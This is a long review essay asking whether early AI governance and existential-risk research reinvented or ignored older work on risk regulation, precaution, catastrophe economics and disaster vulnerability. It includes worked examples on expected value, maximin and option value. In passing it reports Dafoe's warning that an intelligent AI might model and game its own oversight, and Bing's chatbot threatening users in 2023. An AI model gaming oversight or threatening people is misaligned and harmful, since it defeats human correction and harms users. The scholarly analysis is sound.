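# Literatures that early AI governance research overlooked or reinvented

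## What the early field was and what it is accused of

AI governance research is the study of the laws, norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. One branch deals with AI systems far more capable than those already in use, and the catastrophic harm they could do. A small group of researchers built that branch between about 2014 and 2021, many of them at institutes concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects). Critics have since accused researchers in this early field of rediscovering what scholars in older disciplines already knew, often without citing them.

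### Institutes and founding texts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of it. Sandberg lists philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics among its disciplines, and describes an attempt to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures. Their job was to find important topics that nobody yet recognised as important, show that progress was possible, and hand the topics on once they matured. The first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement. Catastrophic risk became prominent with a conference and an edited book in 2008. AI became a main subject more or less by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about what might happen if machines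 surpassed humans at all important tasks.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began at Cambridge in 2012 and took up AI alongside pandemics and environmental threats. By its own account, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of a research group at Yale (2016) and a programme at Oxford (2017). The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2018, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe put the group at almost a dozen people, and GovAI described the whole field as "in its infancy" in its 2018 annual report. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after the university faculty that housed it had frozen its fundraising and hiring and then declined to renew the remaining contracts.

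Besides *Superintelligence*, the early field produced a few shorter texts. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which teams competing to build advanced AI have an incentive to skimp on safety. In 2018 Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn listed what public policy should achieve in a world with superintelligent AI, and a large group led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin published a report on the malicious use of AI.

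### The questions in Dafoe's agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda of 53 pages and 118 footnotes, gives a full list of what the field wanted to know. Dafoe defined AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. He distinguished it from AI safety, the technical work of building such systems to be safe and beneficial. He said he was writing for people who put extreme stakes first, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

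The agenda centers on four possible catastrophes. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could entrench totalitarian rule. New weapons or sudden shifts of power could lead a great power to start a preventive war, or a crisis could escalate faster than people can manage. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values. And competition could lead actors to give up what they care about to keep their power and wealth, without any single disaster. Dafoe treats all four as negative externalities, or harms to people other than those responsible for them.

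Dafoe sorts the research into three clusters. Work on the *technical landscape* asks what AI will be able to do, in what order and how fast, and how much time or performance developers must give up for safety. *AI politics* covers questions such as whether surveillance will make dictatorships more durable, how governments will respond to unemployment and inequality, whether states will support national AI champions, what could start an international AI race and how countries might get out of one. *Ideal governance*, which he calls the least developed of the three, asks which values and institutions the world would choose if it could cooperate.

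He recommends choosing among these questions by importance, tractability and neglect, and he says a question is more likely to be neglected if it falls outside the focus of traditional research communities. A researcher can apply that rule well only after finding out what those communities have studied.

### Five older literatures

Many of Dafoe's questions resemble ones scholars had long asked, such as how much danger a society should accept, how an inspector can oversee a firm that knows more than the inspector does, and what happens to countries that depend on technology owned elsewhere. Five literatures matter most for the charge that the field overlooked or reinvented earlier work.

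Risk regulation is the study of how law and public agencies decide which risks to reduce, by how much and at what cost. Lawmakers who borrow its methods for AI also take on problems known from other fields, which Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* calls "policy baggage".

Regulatory studies examines how rules operate, how inspectors and regulated firms behave, and when different kinds of rules work. Cary Coglianese, a scholar in the field, distinguishes between the rules an agency adopts, firms' compliance, and changes in the underlying problem. According to *exploring known unknowns in the ai regulatory landscape*, he holds that change in the underlying problem is almost always the best measure of whether regulation worked.

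Safety science is the study of how accidents arise in complex technical organisations and how to prevent them. Practitioners of its engineering branch, system safety, treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and institutions.

The political economy of technology is the study of how ownership, labour, states and markets shape which technologies people build and who gains from them. Development studies is the study of economic and social change in poorer countries, including aid, technology transfer and dependency on richer countries.

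### Who makes the charge, and against whom

The bluntest accusation comes from within effective altruism. *Doing EA Better*, a long post of January 2023, accuses the movement's work on existential risk of reinventing the wheel. It says the movement passed over disaster research, futures studies and the social study of science and technology, and tried to derive its methods from first principles. It also says that effective altruists had never engaged with these literatures, rather than having read them and found good arguments against them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) had already called existing approaches to existential risk not yet fit for purpose. They too were insiders, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at CSER.

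Other critics mean technical AI safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed up the references of influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy and unusual data; others dealt with adversarial attacks or with systems that explore unsafely while they learn. These problems continue earlier ones in control theory and reliability engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that talk of existential risk may have overshadowed decades of such work, which is a criticism more of how people describe AI safety than of what its peer-reviewed papers contain. Their review left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the community concerned with existential risk publishes, so it cannot show how that community treats older work.

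*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from system safety to the International AI Safety Report, criticizes the habit of treating safety as a problem for technical fixes. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, language processing researchers make the narrower complaint that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, "reinvent" existing methods.

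Two more critiques are less directly about the early field. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) objects that guidelines for AI developers relabel risk assessment as "red-teaming" and "evaluations". Its main examples are company safety frameworks, most of them released ahead of a summit in February 2025, well after the early field had taken shape. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies lessons from past disasters to responsible AI, a neighbouring field that deals mostly with the harms of present systems.

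*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) comes closest to the early field in date, and also in target, because it counts work on AI arms races, and research agendas for averting them, as part of AI safety. It criticizes the AI safety community for considering society only where humanity's survival is at stake. That criticism can apply to an author who has taken nothing from other people's work.

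A critique of AI safety or existential-risk studies does not automatically apply to AI governance. It might apply, because FHI housed both technical safety and governance researchers, and Dafoe wrote with effective altruists in mind. But he also cites journals of international relations and economics in his footnotes, and the only way to establish which older works governance researchers used is to check the governance texts themselves.

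### Four faults and a test for each

"Reinventing the wheel" can mean at least four things, and they do not deserve equal blame. To tell which of them applies to a given paper, a checker needs a question from the older literature, a result that its scholars reached, and the standard works that report it. The checker can then settle most cases from the paper's text and reference list.

- Non-citation: the author takes up the older question, cites none of the standard works, and does not arrive at the older result either. The question is in the text and the literature is absent from the references.
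- Reinvention: the author states the older result or concept, often under a new name, and again cites none of the literature. The match has to be specific. Economists and everyone else write "externality" without a footnote, and no reader takes the idea for theirs.
- Rejection: the author cites the older works, or at least describes their position, and gives a reason for departing from it. Silence does not count as a reason.
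- Omission: the question itself is missing. A reference list cannot reveal this, since an author who never raises a question has nothing to cite for it. The checker has to search the text for the question in any vocabulary, and then ask whether it fell within the scope the author had set.

Where the author cites the older works and uses what is in them, the charge fails.

This test is limited because a reference list shows what an author cited, and is only weak evidence of what the author had read. Much of the field's work was also never published. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, estimates that on many questions it covers at most 70 per cent of the research, and gives unpublished work as one reason. Researchers could therefore have read a good deal that their published work does not cite.

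### The test on one paragraph

In his account of AI safety, Dafoe compares controlling powerful AI with "the problem of alignment in capitalism", the task of designing laws and regulations under which profit-seeking firms also create value for society. His examples of failure are Enron's accounting, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Theranos deceiving its investors, and Volkswagen deceiving regulators about emissions. He points out that these happened even though the firms employed people with common sense and the institutions governing them were capable of comparable intelligence. A powerful AI system might lack common sense and be much more intelligent than the institutions governing it.

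The central question of regulatory studies is how rules can make profit-seeking firms serve the public. That question appears almost word for word in Dafoe's paragraph, so it was not omitted, but the paragraph has no footnote. Twelve pages later, a section on public opinion and regulation has a single footnote, about Sputnik and American intelligence. Dafoe gives no reason for doing without the scholarship on regulation, so he can't be said to have rejected it.

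Reinvention is harder to judge. "Alignment in capitalism" looks like a new name for an old idea, but Dafoe puts the old name, "avoiding market failures", next to it in brackets. Market failure is textbook economics that nobody would credit to him, so his paragraph omits a citation but doesn't reinvent the concept.

Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that recognised an official test and cut emissions during it. A scholar of regulation would ask which kinds of inspection a firm can game and what an agency can do about it. Dafoe does not ask this about firms, yet on the next page he warns that an intelligent AI system might model and game its own oversight. Research on how inspectors catch cheating firms would have been directly useful to him there.

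One page before the paragraph on capitalism, Dafoe writes that complex systems, especially fast-moving and tightly coupled ones, can lead to "normal accidents". He cites Charles Perrow, the sociologist who coined the term, and a 2018 paper by Matthijs Maas that applies it to AI, so the charge of not citing safety science fails here. The agenda also touches on regulation in a footnote in the chapter on international security, which refers to a reading list on industry self-regulation that Sophie-Charlotte Fischer compiled in 2018. Somebody close to the group was evidently reading in that area, though the footnote includes none of the research's findings.

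The early researchers differed as much as their writings. While working at FHI, Miles Brundage wrote a dissertation that applied responsible research and innovation to AI. Members of this school of thought try to bring foresight and public values into research while it is under way, and Brundage found that its methods had substantial potential. He thanked Bostrom and Dafoe, among other colleagues. CISAC's notice for Dafoe's Stanford talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, says that work on AI governance must draw on "the full body of social science and policy expertise".

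Dafoe anticipated the accusation in the agenda. He wrote that AI governance researchers should learn from political scientists and political economists, and recruit them, "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". He was thinking of people who study constitutions, voting rules and political systems. Elsewhere he listed other expertise the work would need, including economic modelling, forecasting, the history of technology, international relations, national security, ethics and psychology. He did not present the lists as complete, but none of them includes regulation, safety engineering or development studies.

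## Precaution and catastrophic risk in law and economics

Long before Dafoe wrote his agenda, scholars of risk regulation were studying a question close to his, which was how much a society should spend to avert a disaster that will probably never happen. By 2009, lawyers and economists had several competing answers and understood much about the flaws in each.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

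The best-known answer is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes two versions that differ in strength. At Rio in 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in 1998 and dropped the condition about cost, saying that people should take precautions against a threatened harm even before science has fully established cause and effect.

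In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) criticized the strongest form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk. He called it "literally paralyzing" because, in the cases that matter, every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A regulator who applied it to nuclear power would have to forbid both the reactors and the coal plants that would run in their place.

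Defenders answer that the risks on the two sides are often very unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, for example, argues that offshore oil drilling risks irreversible harm, while saving energy instead carries no appreciable risk. That may be right about oil, but defenders who argue this way concede part of Sunstein's point, since somebody has to compare the two sides to know which is worse.

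In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave analysts a method for comparing the risk that a protective measure reduces with the new risks it creates, which they called countervailing risks. Wiener (2005) applied the idea to global catastrophe in a review of two books on catastrophe and collapse. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth, and a tax on greenhouse gases might speed the switch to an energy source with its own small chance of catastrophe. He argued that anyone who worries about improbable disasters must also consider the improbable disasters that prevention might cause.

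### Putting a price on extinction

Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe* in 2004. He considered only events that could end all human life, which excluded even the influenza of 1918. He paid most attention to four: a large asteroid, abrupt climate change, a bioterrorist attack with an engineered pathogen, and a particle accelerator accident that shrinks the Earth to a small lump. He used benefit-cost analysis, which people of his school had often used to argue against regulation. He took the 6 billion people then alive, added an arbitrary 6 billion for future generations, and valued each life at $50,000, which gave a loss from extinction of $600 trillion.

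Wiener pointed out that the US government was using about $7 million per life to assess health rules, which would value the 6 billion living people alone at $42 quadrillion. Posner meant his own figure as a minimum, because prevention that is worthwhile at $50,000 a life is also worthwhile at any higher value. Posner recommended better asteroid detection, a risk review for new science projects, a tax on greenhouse gases, an international bioweapons agency, and tighter security against bioterrorists, even if this somewhat reduced civil liberties.

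The economist Martin Weitzman found a problem with Posner's method of multiplying a probability by a loss. For climate change, nobody knows how bad the worst case is, and very bad outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Suppose that losses ten times as large are ten times less likely. Losses between 10 and 100 units then add as much to the expected total as losses between 1 and 10, losses between 100 and 1,000 add the same again, and the sum grows without limit. Weitzman showed in 2009 that the expected loss can be infinite under such conditions. An analyst can avoid this by setting a largest possible loss, but the answer then depends on a number that no data support. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result requires rather special assumptions about risk aversion as well as a fat tail.

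Sunstein, meanwhile, had proposed a narrower precautionary principle to replace the one he rejected. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and an article of the same year, he argued that regulators should take special care over catastrophic harms, partly because people underrate very large losses and politicians put off costly measures whose benefits come late. Under his principle, regulators who can estimate the probability of a harm start from the expected loss and may add a margin, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to lose. Regulators who can't estimate it may concentrate on the worst case, as long as they also consider the costs of precautions and the risks those precautions create.

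For irreversible harms, he could draw on work published in 1974 by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately by Claude Henry. They showed that an irreversible step, such as flooding a valley, is worth less than it appears if better information is coming, because nobody can act on that information afterwards. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, examined why governments neglect catastrophes too rare to learn from. In a tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, but they can see it running down and learn to stop. He argued that people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes because nobody remembers an earlier case, huge death tolls leave people numb, and legal penalties deter poorly when no court may survive to impose them. He thought the impossibility of learning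 from experience was a better argument for early precaution than uncertainty was.

### The rules applied to one safeguard

These ideas lead to different decisions even in a simple case. A catastrophe would cost 100 units (L) and has a 1 per cent chance of happening (p). A safeguard that prevents it completely costs 2 units (C).

- Expected value: buy the safeguard if p × L is greater than C.
- Maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means buying if L is greater than C, whatever p is.
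- Option value: postpone the irreversible step if the delay costs less than min(C, p × L) − p × C.

The third formula compares the expected cost of deciding now with that of deciding after learning whether the catastrophe is coming. Someone who decides now bears the cost of the safeguard or the expected loss, whichever is smaller. Someone who learns first buys the safeguard only if the catastrophe is coming, which costs p × C on average. The difference between these two amounts is the most that waiting can be worth, since real studies never give such a clear answer.

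At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected loss is 1 unit, so a regulator who follows expected value would not pay 2. Under maximin, the regulator compares a certain loss of 2 with a possible loss of 100 and pays. Waiting for a perfect answer is worth up to 0.98 units (1 − 0.02). The table varies the probability and assumes a delay costs half a unit.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Expected value | Maximin | Most that waiting is worth | Option value, if delay costs 0.5 |
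|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | decline | buy | 0.10 | don't wait |
| 1% | 1 | decline | buy | 0.98 | wait |
| 2% | 2 | indifferent | buy | 1.96 | wait |
| 5% | 5 | buy | buy | 1.90 | wait |

The expected-value decision changes at 2 per cent and the decision to wait changes at about 0.5 per cent, while the maximin decision never changes. Sunstein's margin falls between the two thresholds, because a regulator who counts catastrophic losses double will buy at anything above 1 per cent.

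Now suppose the safeguard has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a different catastrophe, also costing 100, which is a countervailing risk in Graham and Wiener's terms. Under expected value, this risk adds 0.5 to the safeguard's expected cost and raises the threshold from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Under maximin, it reverses the decision, even if the chance is only one in a billion, because the worst outcome is now 102 with the safeguard and 100 without it. Maximin is therefore a poor general rule, and Sunstein had reason to confine it to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities.

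The advice to wait also assumes that the danger does not begin until the study ends. If the hazardous activity is already under way and half of the danger falls before then, delaying the safeguard costs 0.51 units at a 1 per cent chance and 2.55 at 5 per cent. Waiting is still the cheapest choice at 1 per cent, but at 5 per cent it costs more than buying the safeguard at once.

### Maxipok

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) proposed a rule of thumb he called maxipok. It says that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

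Bostrom's argument rests on expected value. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be at least 10^16 future human lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom also gave much larger estimates that include space settlement and minds running on computers, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

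Posner had done the same kind of multiplication with 12 billion lives. Bostrom's most cautious figure is about 800,000 times as large, which accounts for most of the practical difference between them. In the example, raising the loss from 100 units to 100 million lowers the break-even chance from 2 per cent to 2 in 100 million. Maxipok is shorthand for the conclusion that, with stakes this large, someone who maximises expected value would adopt almost any safeguard that works.

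Maxipok and maximin lead to the same choice about the perfect safeguard, but to different choices about one that only halves the risk. Under maximin, the second safeguard is a waste of money, since the worst case is still possible and would now cost 2 units more. Under maxipok, it is worth having because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99 to 99.5 per cent. Bostrom rejected maximin for a related reason. Nobody can remove existential risk entirely, so a consistent follower of maximin would assume that the end is coming and enjoy the time left.

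Maxipok has a weakness that Wiener had already found in Posner's subject, catastrophic risk. The smaller the probabilities analysts are willing to consider, the more catastrophes they can imagine, and if each counts as an infinite loss, setting priorities becomes nearly impossible. Bostrom acknowledged unresolved problems with infinite values and tiny probabilities in a footnote, but set them aside.

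A newer objection comes from within longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that the rule assumes a future that is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. They think values, institutions and the distribution of power could become permanent this century, in which case people could greatly improve the long-term future without changing the chance of an existential catastrophe.

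### What Bostrom cited and what he left out

Bostrom (2013) cites Posner and a manuscript by Weitzman for the claim that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice, and he lists Posner and Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* in a note on books about global catastrophic risks. He doesn't discuss their arguments, but he knew the works and pointed readers to them, so it is wrong to say that the economics of catastrophe went uncited.

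The list also includes papers that existential-risk researchers had published in the risk field's journals, two in *Risk Analysis* and one in the *Journal of Risk Research*. In the last of these, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that when a calculation gives a very small probability of disaster, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the calculation is wrong. Bostrom uses this point early in his article. It can matter for larger probabilities too. Suppose the 1 per cent in the example comes from an analysis with a 5 per cent chance of being badly flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of happening. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or 2.45 per cent, and the safeguard becomes worth buying. Weitzman's fat tails similarly come from doubt about the model itself, and on this subject the existential-risk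 researchers contributed to the older field.

Bostrom's reference list omits Graham, Wiener, Arrow, Fisher and Henry, although he used ideas like theirs. He described what Graham and Wiener call countervailing risks when he wrote that clumsy attempts at prevention could easily produce a net increase in existential risk, and that surveillance strong enough to stop every dangerous group might bring permanent repression. He also argued that people who are unsure of their ultimate aims should see "great option value" in preserving their ability to recognise value and steer the future. This argument applies the 1974 option-value result of Arrow and Fisher, and of Henry, to what people may learn about their own values rather than about a valley.

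Bostrom's use of option value comes close to reinvention, because it matches a specific concept in economics and he does not cite that literature. But he kept the economists' name for it, so hardly anyone would credit him with the concept, and he applied it to moral uncertainty, which goes well beyond the original. Countervailing risk is a stronger case of reinvention. He had the concept but not its name or the method that went with it, which would have required him to estimate the danger of each remedy alongside the danger it was meant to reduce.

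Existential risk research preceded law and economics on the limits of learning from experience. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, two years before Posner's book and fourteen before Wiener's article. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) later hosted a public lecture by Wiener, and CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* places his theory under existential risk in its subtitle.

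Bostrom's article never mentions the precautionary principle, or Sunstein's objection that it can forbid every option. Bostrom's maxipok rule partly answers that objection. Under the rule, people choose the option with the highest probability of an OK outcome, so risks on both sides count and at least one option is always permitted. But these probabilities can be hard to estimate. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe along with extinction, so developing a dangerous technology and banning it forever can both be existential risks. If nobody can say which is more likely to end in catastrophe, maxipok gives no more guidance than the strong precautionary principle does.

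The usual reply to critics from ordinary risk regulation is that extinction is a different kind of loss. Bostrom takes the argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also destroys all the history that would have followed. This is a good reason to think Posner's figure of 6 billion future people is too low. The argument was also available within risk regulation, where Wiener had objected in 2005 that Posner's figures neglect the difference in kind between losing many lives and losing all of humanity. But the reply affects only the size of the loss, so a regulator still has to know whether a safeguard works and what new dangers it brings.

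### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

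Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

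He argues against waiting because a surveillance system able to stop every such person would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours ahead. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it largely unused. Economists would call this buying an option, and the argument matches the version of the example in which the danger arrives before the study ends.

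Bostrom himself acknowledges the obvious countervailing risk that a system of "turnkey totalitarianism" might fall into the wrong hands. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times could pre-empt a worse one begun in a crisis, and that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He claims only to have found one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, which other reasons might outweigh. Still, Graham and Wiener designed their method for exactly this kind of trade-off, and he discusses it only qualitatively, without assigning probabilities.

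The difference-in-kind reply does not help much here, because Bostrom deliberately set his threshold below extinction. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. His more modest proposals are also familiar. He suggests closer monitoring of biotechnology, and asks funders and ethics committees to consider how research might help bioterrorists. Fifteen years earlier, Posner had proposed a bioweapons agency and a catastrophe review for new science projects, in a book that Bostrom cited in 2013.

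### The dispute over evidence in 2025

The same disagreement arose over whether governments should regulate AI before anyone has observed the harm. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues wrote that year that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of catastrophic risk from very advanced AI are meaningless without past data to calibrate them, and that policymakers should not act on them. Sunstein had started from the same lack of probabilities but concluded that regulators may need to give the worst case extra attention.

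Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. The firms that regulation would affect do or fund much of the research, and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose.

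Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 such goals and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all have substantial room to pursue them. The option-value formula supports this approach, because waiting is valuable only if information arrives in the meantime. If nobody investigates for a year, the estimated probability of the danger stays at 1 per cent. At that probability, the safeguard costing 2 units isn't worth it on expected value, but a disclosure rule costing less than 0.98 could be, if it revealed the danger in time. Bommasani and his co-authors need not object, since they also asked for incident reporting and monitoring, though according to Casper and colleagues they did not say what part regulators should play.

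Policymakers must also decide whether to impose costly rules while the evidence is still coming in. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, borrow from public health to argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time. Border closures do the most good early in a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease, and may be useless by the time they know more. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how fast its harms would spread, which is disputed.

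It also depends on whether the rule or the harm is harder to undo, and some rules are much easier to undo than others. Kolt and colleagues note that the October 2023 US executive order on AI imposed binding reporting requirements, and that President Trump revoked it in January 2025. They expect the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, although officials can change some key provisions without reopening the whole law.

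## What disaster research says risk is made of

Lawyers and economists who study catastrophe usually start from the probability of a disaster and the size of the loss. Disaster researchers ask what causes the loss. Earthquakes and storms of similar strength kill far more people in some places than in others, so an event's strength can't fully explain the damage.

### The four parts

Disaster researchers call the event or process that could do harm the hazard. Exposure means the people, buildings and systems in its path. Vulnerability means how easily they come to harm when it reaches them, which depends on construction, wealth, institutions and much else. A common shorthand multiplies the three:

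Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Suppose two cities of a million people each face a 1 per cent chance per year of the same earthquake. In Northport, planners have kept most housing off the soft ground that shakes hardest. 200,000 people live there, and strict building codes mean that 1 in 10,000 of them would die, so the earthquake would kill 20 people. In Southport, 800,000 people live on soft ground in unreinforced brick houses, and 1 in 50 of them would die, so it would kill 16,000. The hazard is identical, but Southport's death toll is 800 times as high because its exposure is 4 times as high and its vulnerability is 200 times as high.

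Southport's officials can use this breakdown to decide where to spend money. Moving 600,000 people off the soft ground would cut the toll to 4,000, while rebuilding to Northport's standard would cut it to 80 without moving anyone. Looking only at the hazard would leave them no options, because nobody can stop an earthquake.

Climate researchers have added a fourth part, the response. According to Cremer and Kemp, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, counts risks from responses alongside the other three. If Southport's officials crowd 400,000 survivors into camps where disease kills 1 in 100, their response adds 4,000 deaths to the 16,000. Graham and Wiener called this idea countervailing risk, so scholars in two older literatures had it.

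### Cremer and Kemp's charge

Cremer and Kemp argued in 2021 that the dominant approach to existential risk equates risk with hazard and ignores this literature. They call this the techno-utopian approach because it combines hopes for a technologically transformed humanity with a utilitarian concern for the vast number of people who might live in the future. They trace it to Bostrom's articles of 2002 and 2013.

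Cremer and Kemp begin by arguing that most of the best-known books and papers on risk address the wrong question. These works go through a short list of hazards, typically engineered pandemics, advanced AI, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, and assess whether each could end humanity or ruin its prospects. Adding up the direct effects of each hazard leaves out the weaknesses societies already have, the interactions between hazards, and the way a failure in one system can spread to the next.

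Their first example is volcanic eruptions. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a widely read book on existential risk, considers super-eruptions, but a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it damaged infrastructure that many other systems depend on. Their second example is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying doesn't seem to threaten a global catastrophe directly, but if a war or a solar flare interrupted it for long enough, the warming it had masked would return quickly, probably with catastrophic results.

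Cremer and Kemp then argue that the search for a single cause of extinction distorts priorities. There is little evidence to test stories about a technology that nobody has built yet, while scientists know much more about climate change. This makes it easier to tell a complete story of extinction by AI, so researchers tend to rank AI higher. Ord distinguishes direct risks from "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing it, but Cremer and Kemp think nobody understands society well enough to draw that line. They would rather ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the world's present weaknesses, and by what plausible routes.

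Finally, they note that measures against catastrophe can be dangerous themselves, and they think the dominant approach is especially likely to overlook this. They suspect that many researchers believe technology can't be stopped, and so see little point in studying how to reduce people's exposure to it. They don't want anyone to give up studying hazards.

The claim that these texts equate risk with hazard is too strong for some of them. Ord's risk factors cover much of what disaster researchers call vulnerability. Bostrom's vulnerable world argument is largely about a vulnerability, the semi-anarchic default condition, which his main remedies are meant to correct. The last of the four catastrophes in Dafoe's agenda, the slow erosion of values by competition, involves no single hazard.

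To show how little the alternatives had caught on, Cremer and Kemp counted citations on Google Scholar on 10 May 2021. Bostrom's two papers together had 1,046, and a 2018 paper that uses vulnerability and exposure had 24. They call this an imperfect comparison, and it does exaggerate the gap, because Bostrom's papers had been out for about 19 and 8 years and the 2018 paper for only 3. Bostrom's papers averaged roughly 39 citations per paper per year and the 2018 paper 8, a ratio of about 5 instead of 44, which is still large. People can also cite Bostrom for his definition and then use a different method.

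### Earlier attempts from inside the field

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018), the paper with 24 citations, applied the same three-part disaster formula to existential risk. A boring apocalypse, in their sense, is a slow collapse in which an ordinary shock or a series of small ones brings down a society that is already fragile. Liu, Lauta and Maas had presented the work in 2016 at CSER's first conference on catastrophic risk. Maas also wrote the paper on normal accidents that Dafoe cited.

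Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for regular food. Others come from failing to build a defence (there is no system for deflecting asteroids) or from building carelessly, as with centralised power grids that a solar flare could knock out. A few are deliberate. A nuclear power that keeps missiles ready to launch on warning accepts some risk of accidental war to deter its enemies. Exposure can be deliberate too. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would remain unsafe.

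The sorting is useful because laws can change what people neglect or choose, but not human biology. Liu and colleagues also worry that removing one spectacular hazard could create a false sense of security, since social strife or ecosystem collapse could still bring disaster decades later.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), also from CSER, breaks risk down differently, by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people failed to prevent or contain it. An asteroid strike becomes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect the asteroid and dust spreads through the atmosphere, blocking sunlight long enough to ruin the food supply.

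They applied the first two questions to eight scenarios, including weaponised AI. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war all threatened food by blocking sunlight. Finding ways to produce food with little sun would therefore help with all three, and may deserve more attention than it gets from people who study each hazard alone. The classification was also meant to show policymakers which academic disciplines to consult about a given risk.

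For their third question, Avin and colleagues took an approach similar to the Sendai Framework, an agreement on reducing disaster risk that 187 UN member states adopted in 2015. But they didn't think existing disaster practice was enough, because recovery and compensation are inadequate when there is little time to react and no second chance.

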